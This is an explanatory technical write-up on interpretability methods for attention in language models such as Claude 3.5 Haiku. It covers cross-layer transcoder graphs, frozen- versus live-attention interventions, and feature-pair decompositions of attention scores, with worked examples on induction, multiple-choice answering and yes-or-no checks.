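Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence as it went the first time. Small attention-only transformers can do this with two heads. The first head copies information about each token to the next token, so the residual stream at "Sally" contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. The second, called an induction head, uses this information to attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next.

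The CLT graph for Haiku has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit at the end. These edges are correct, because attention heads did copy "Sally" from there, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "sad" or "visiting". Since older methods could explain this, Ameisen and colleagues concede that one might call their graph a step backward.

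The acronym prompt has a similar gap. In its graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns. Suppressing the "National" features with attention frozen couldn't test this, because freezing the patterns would block that contribution.

### Why a frozen edit agrees with the graph

Frozen attention is one reason why constrained patching nearly always confirms a direct edge. If an experimenter multiplies a source feature $s$ by a steering factor $M$, over a range that ends at the layer where the target $t$ reads, the target's input can only change by

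$$\Delta h_t=(M-1)\,A_{s\to t},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge weight in the graph, apart from any change in the normalization denominators. This holds even if the CLT has the mechanism wrong, so only the knock-on effects are a real test of the graph.

Such an experiment also can't reveal a direct edge that the graph leaves out because the effect runs through attention patterns. The two-token head can stand for the one that copies "Sally". A "Sally" feature at the first token supplies the value of 1. The score of 2 is the product of two other features, one at the first token for an aunt's name and one at the last token for a name coming next.

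| Feature removed | Direct edge to the head's output | Change with frozen attention | Change with live attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 0.88 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| "Name of an aunt" | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| "A name comes next" | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

The frozen-attention experiment agrees with the graph in all three rows, even though the graph is missing two features that matter. The effects in the last two rows can't be added. Removing either feature eliminates the whole score, so removing both lowers the output by 0.38, not 0.76.

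### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of attention patterns. It relies on the fact that a head's score, before the softmax, is a product of two residual streams:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k .$$

The stream $x_q$ belongs to the query token, which does the attending, and $x_k$ to the key token, which receives the attention. The matrix $W_{QK}$ depends only on the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors $v$ with activations $a$, plus a bias and an error, the score becomes

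$$\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\;v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\;+\;\text{terms with biases and errors},$$

with $i$ running over the features at the query token and $j$ over those at the key token. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. A hundred active features at each token give 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by size and read the largest.

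They also need to know which heads carry a given edge. With CLT features this is hard, because an edge that spans several layers can run through any sequence of heads. In a model with twelve heads per layer, an edge across five layers has $13^5$ possible routes, or about 371,000, even before counting the different tokens on the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the CLT with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, and head $h$ contributes

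$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\cdot A_h(p_s,p_t)$$

to it, where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV circuit and $A_h(p_s,p_t)$ its attention weight between the two tokens. They call this the head loading.

The drawback is that effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so those attributions may hold only very close to the prompt. The graph also loses the short paths that come from features writing to many layers. In principle, the sum over pairs could use CLT features instead, with each feature's decoder vectors summed through the layer below the head. That would explain the score of a chosen head, but it wouldn't show which heads are behind an edge.

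The sum also accounts only for the attention score, not the final attention weight. The softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because "sad" has a low score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every token, including pairs that lower a score, but someone has to inspect them by hand.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" appear to search both for any name and specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle. One step earlier, the heads that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" match features for a first name at "Sally" with features for a title before a name, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These categories are broader than the exact repeat a head looks for in the textbook account of induction. Kamath and colleagues leave out information about position, which would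 matter if the text named several people with titles.

To test the final step, they selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the input to the selected heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

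In the steered heads, this edit changes the weights $A$ but not the values $V$, so it isolates the second term of the decomposition. An edit with frozen attention isolates the first term. If a CLT experiment had removed the same features with attention frozen, the answer would probably still have been "Sally".

An attention score can also have several independent sources. When a prompt mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query token match features for "token after Mary" at the key token, and aunt-or-uncle features at the two tokens match each other. Kamath and colleagues found no strong mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle features. A search for one combined property would have produced them, so at least two separate matches contribute to the score.

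A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread applies the method to a head that helps with rhyme. In an ordinary induction head, the strongest pair would match the current token with a token that follows an earlier copy of it. This head matches sounds instead. When it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the strongest pairs involve a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

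### The end of World War II

Ameisen and colleagues also ask Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the CLT graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which is active on the correct option. A direct path from the token "B" also contributes. The graph shows how the letter reached the output, but it omits the step that singled out 1945.

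Ameisen and colleagues looked further by hand and found three features that seem active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Activating them on option C made Haiku answer "C". They report that freezing attention "locks the answer" and conclude from this that the choice depends on attention patterns. The edit on option C must therefore have left attention free to change.

They did not know whether the "correct answer" features attract attention directly as keys or act in some other way, and they had no evidence of a matching query feature at the end of the prompt. Another possibility was that the model tags "B" and "1945" as belonging together, and that a head uses the tag to find the letter.

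Kamath and colleagues explained part of this. A fairly small set of heads carries the edges from option B to the answer. In these heads, "correct answer" features at the key token interact with both the bias at the query token and query features for a context that calls for a multiple-choice answer. The bias is the same on every prompt, so the heads are always biased towards attending to correct answers, and more strongly when a question requires one.

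They steered "correct answer" features on the key side, over the tokens from the start of each option's content to the start of the next option's. They first pushed the features down on option B alone, then did the same while pushing them up on A or on C. They regard the results as validation of the mechanism. Together with the earlier edit on option C, the results are good evidence that the features influence which option Haiku picks.

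It is much less clear how Haiku recognises the correct option. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hide most of the input from other tokens, so the trace stops there.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that such features can't fully explain how any model answers multiple-choice questions. If the options come before the question, an option's tokens can't attend to the question, so no feature at those tokens can mark the option as correct. The same problem arises when a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first hand is correct depends on the second, which comes later.

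The post tests this on three combinations of Llama 3 models and question types where accuracy was above 90% in both orders. The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, answered simple science questions with 98.6% accuracy when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. In each combination, the heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly the same in both orders, and the top ones had identical ranks.

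The theoretical point is sound, but the list of heads is weaker evidence. A head's direct contribution shows what it writes, not why it attended where it did. The same head could find the right letter by matching a "correct answer" feature in one order and something else in the other. Comparing the strongest pairs of features in those heads would show whether this happens. According to the post, its method could miss a "correct answer" circuit that uses the same heads, and its results cover only one family of models.

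Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, propose that a model first picks an answer by its content and then binds it to a letter. This fits both findings fairly well. "Correct answer" features could belong to the first stage when the question comes first, while heads that fetch the letter carry out the second stage in either order.

### The same features through different heads

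CLT graphs also hide what each attention head contributes to an edge, because they add up all the heads behind it. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku two yes-or-no questions, whether the color of a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both graphs, features at "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer. The "banana" features differ a little between the prompts, but the differences don't explain why one prompt leads to "Yes" and the other to "No".

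Two sets of heads explain this. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carry the edge when the color is yellow, and discordance heads carry it when the color is red. Pairs of "banana" and "yellow" features raise the score of the concordance heads and lower that of the discordance heads, while pairs of "banana" and "red" features do the reverse.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature in the query input of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads required stronger steering. They suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while failing one is enough to reject it.

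The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23" and its false counterpart with a 6, so they aren't specific to colors. Kamath and colleagues didn't find clear evidence in either case that Haiku first computes the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

A third example asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The original graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but does not show what turns one into the other. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited features for "opposite" on the query side of the heads involved, Haiku became much less likely to say "large" and began to produce words such as "faible", which is closer in meaning to "petit". If attention had been frozen, that edit could not have changed what these heads attended to.

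### Running the same edit with attention free

A feature may still be important if intervening on it with attention frozen has no effect, because it may act only by changing where heads attend, as the aunt-or-uncle features appear to do. If the intervention does have an effect, the content that the feature supplies matters as long as the heads keep attending to the same tokens, but it may matter less when their attention can change.

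Freezing attention hid an effect in the first example, but it can also exaggerate one. Suppose both tokens in that example have a value of 1, so the head outputs 1. An edit removes the first token's value and also the feature behind its score of 2. With frozen attention, the head still puts 88% of its weight on the first token, whose value is now 0, and the output falls to 0.12. With live attention, the weight splits evenly between the two tokens and the output is 0.50.

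Something like this seems to happen in Haiku. In a footnote, Kamath and colleagues report that when they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they could produce the same effect on the "Sally" prompt by steering fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation when they removed attention layers.

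That footnote and the locked answer on the World War II question are the closest published comparisons found of the same edit with attention frozen and with attention free to change. Neither gives output probabilities for the two versions side by side. Making that comparison would take only one more run of the model, and the difference between the two runs would measure how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

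A null result with live attention isn't conclusive either, because removing a feature that contributes much of an attention score can barely change the attention weights. If two tokens have attention scores of 8 and 0, the first gets 99.97% of the weight. Removing a feature that supplies half of the 8 still leaves that token with 98.2%.

Choosing the right layers for a CLT edit also matters more when attention is live. A head at layer 10 reads a stream that contains the feature's decoder vectors from all earlier layers. Suppose the score is again 2 and the later layers write half of the feature's component independently of the source layer. Source-only injection then removes only half of the score, and the output falls by 0.15 instead of 0.38. If additive injection overshoots by a third, the score drops to −0.67 and the output falls by 0.54, which is 42% too much.

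Negative steering factors can mislead in a different way, because each pair of query and key features contributes to the attention score as a product. If an experimenter applies a factor of −1 to matching features at both the query and the key token, the signs cancel and the pair contributes as much as before. This would happen on the "Mary Sue" prompt with a supernode that included the aunt-or-uncle features at both tokens. A factor of 0 at either token would eliminate the contribution.

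### Replacing the attention layers too

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention scores of the model's original heads. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier raised a difficulty with this, attention superposition, in which a single behaviour may be spread over several heads, each with its own QK circuit. An alternative is to train a replacement for attention whose parts are easier to interpret, just as transcoders replace MLPs.

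*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces such a replacement, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lorsa replaces an attention layer's original heads with many very simple ones, only a few of which are active at a time. In one experiment, the paper combines Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer.

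The procedure for attention scores resembles that of Kamath and colleagues. It multiplies features at the query and key tokens through the QK circuit and looks for the pairs that contribute most. Alternating this kind of analysis, done by ablation in the QK circuit, with attribution through the transcoder features and Lorsa heads produced a clear graph of induction. The graph includes the matching step, which is missing from the CLT graph for "Aunt Sally".

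Induction was already well understood, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can recover a known circuit. The two-layer model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour, or any graph involving transcoder features. The paper proposes combining Lorsa with CLTs on a larger model, where replacing the attention layers would add further reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues had this problem with two other designs that put sparse features on the attention layers. Errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose sparse autoencoders on the stream instead.

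The basic idea predates both methods. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) built linear graphs from transcoders and attention heads' OV circuits, and examined how single features contribute to attention scores.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tries to reduce the number of heads and feature pairs a person has to inspect by training a language model further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attribution behind an average graph edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the dense model. These simpler circuits were found in the retrained model, though, and the original GPT-2 may work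 differently.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a small number of directions in a head's query and key vectors, without changing the model. Attention is high when a query and a key align along these directions. In language models, the method found directions for categories of meaning and for binding, which marks that two items belong together. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't rule out binding as an alternative explanation for the World War II question. Applying the method to multiple-choice prompts could show whether the heads rely on a "correct answer" feature, a tag that links "B" to "1945", or both.
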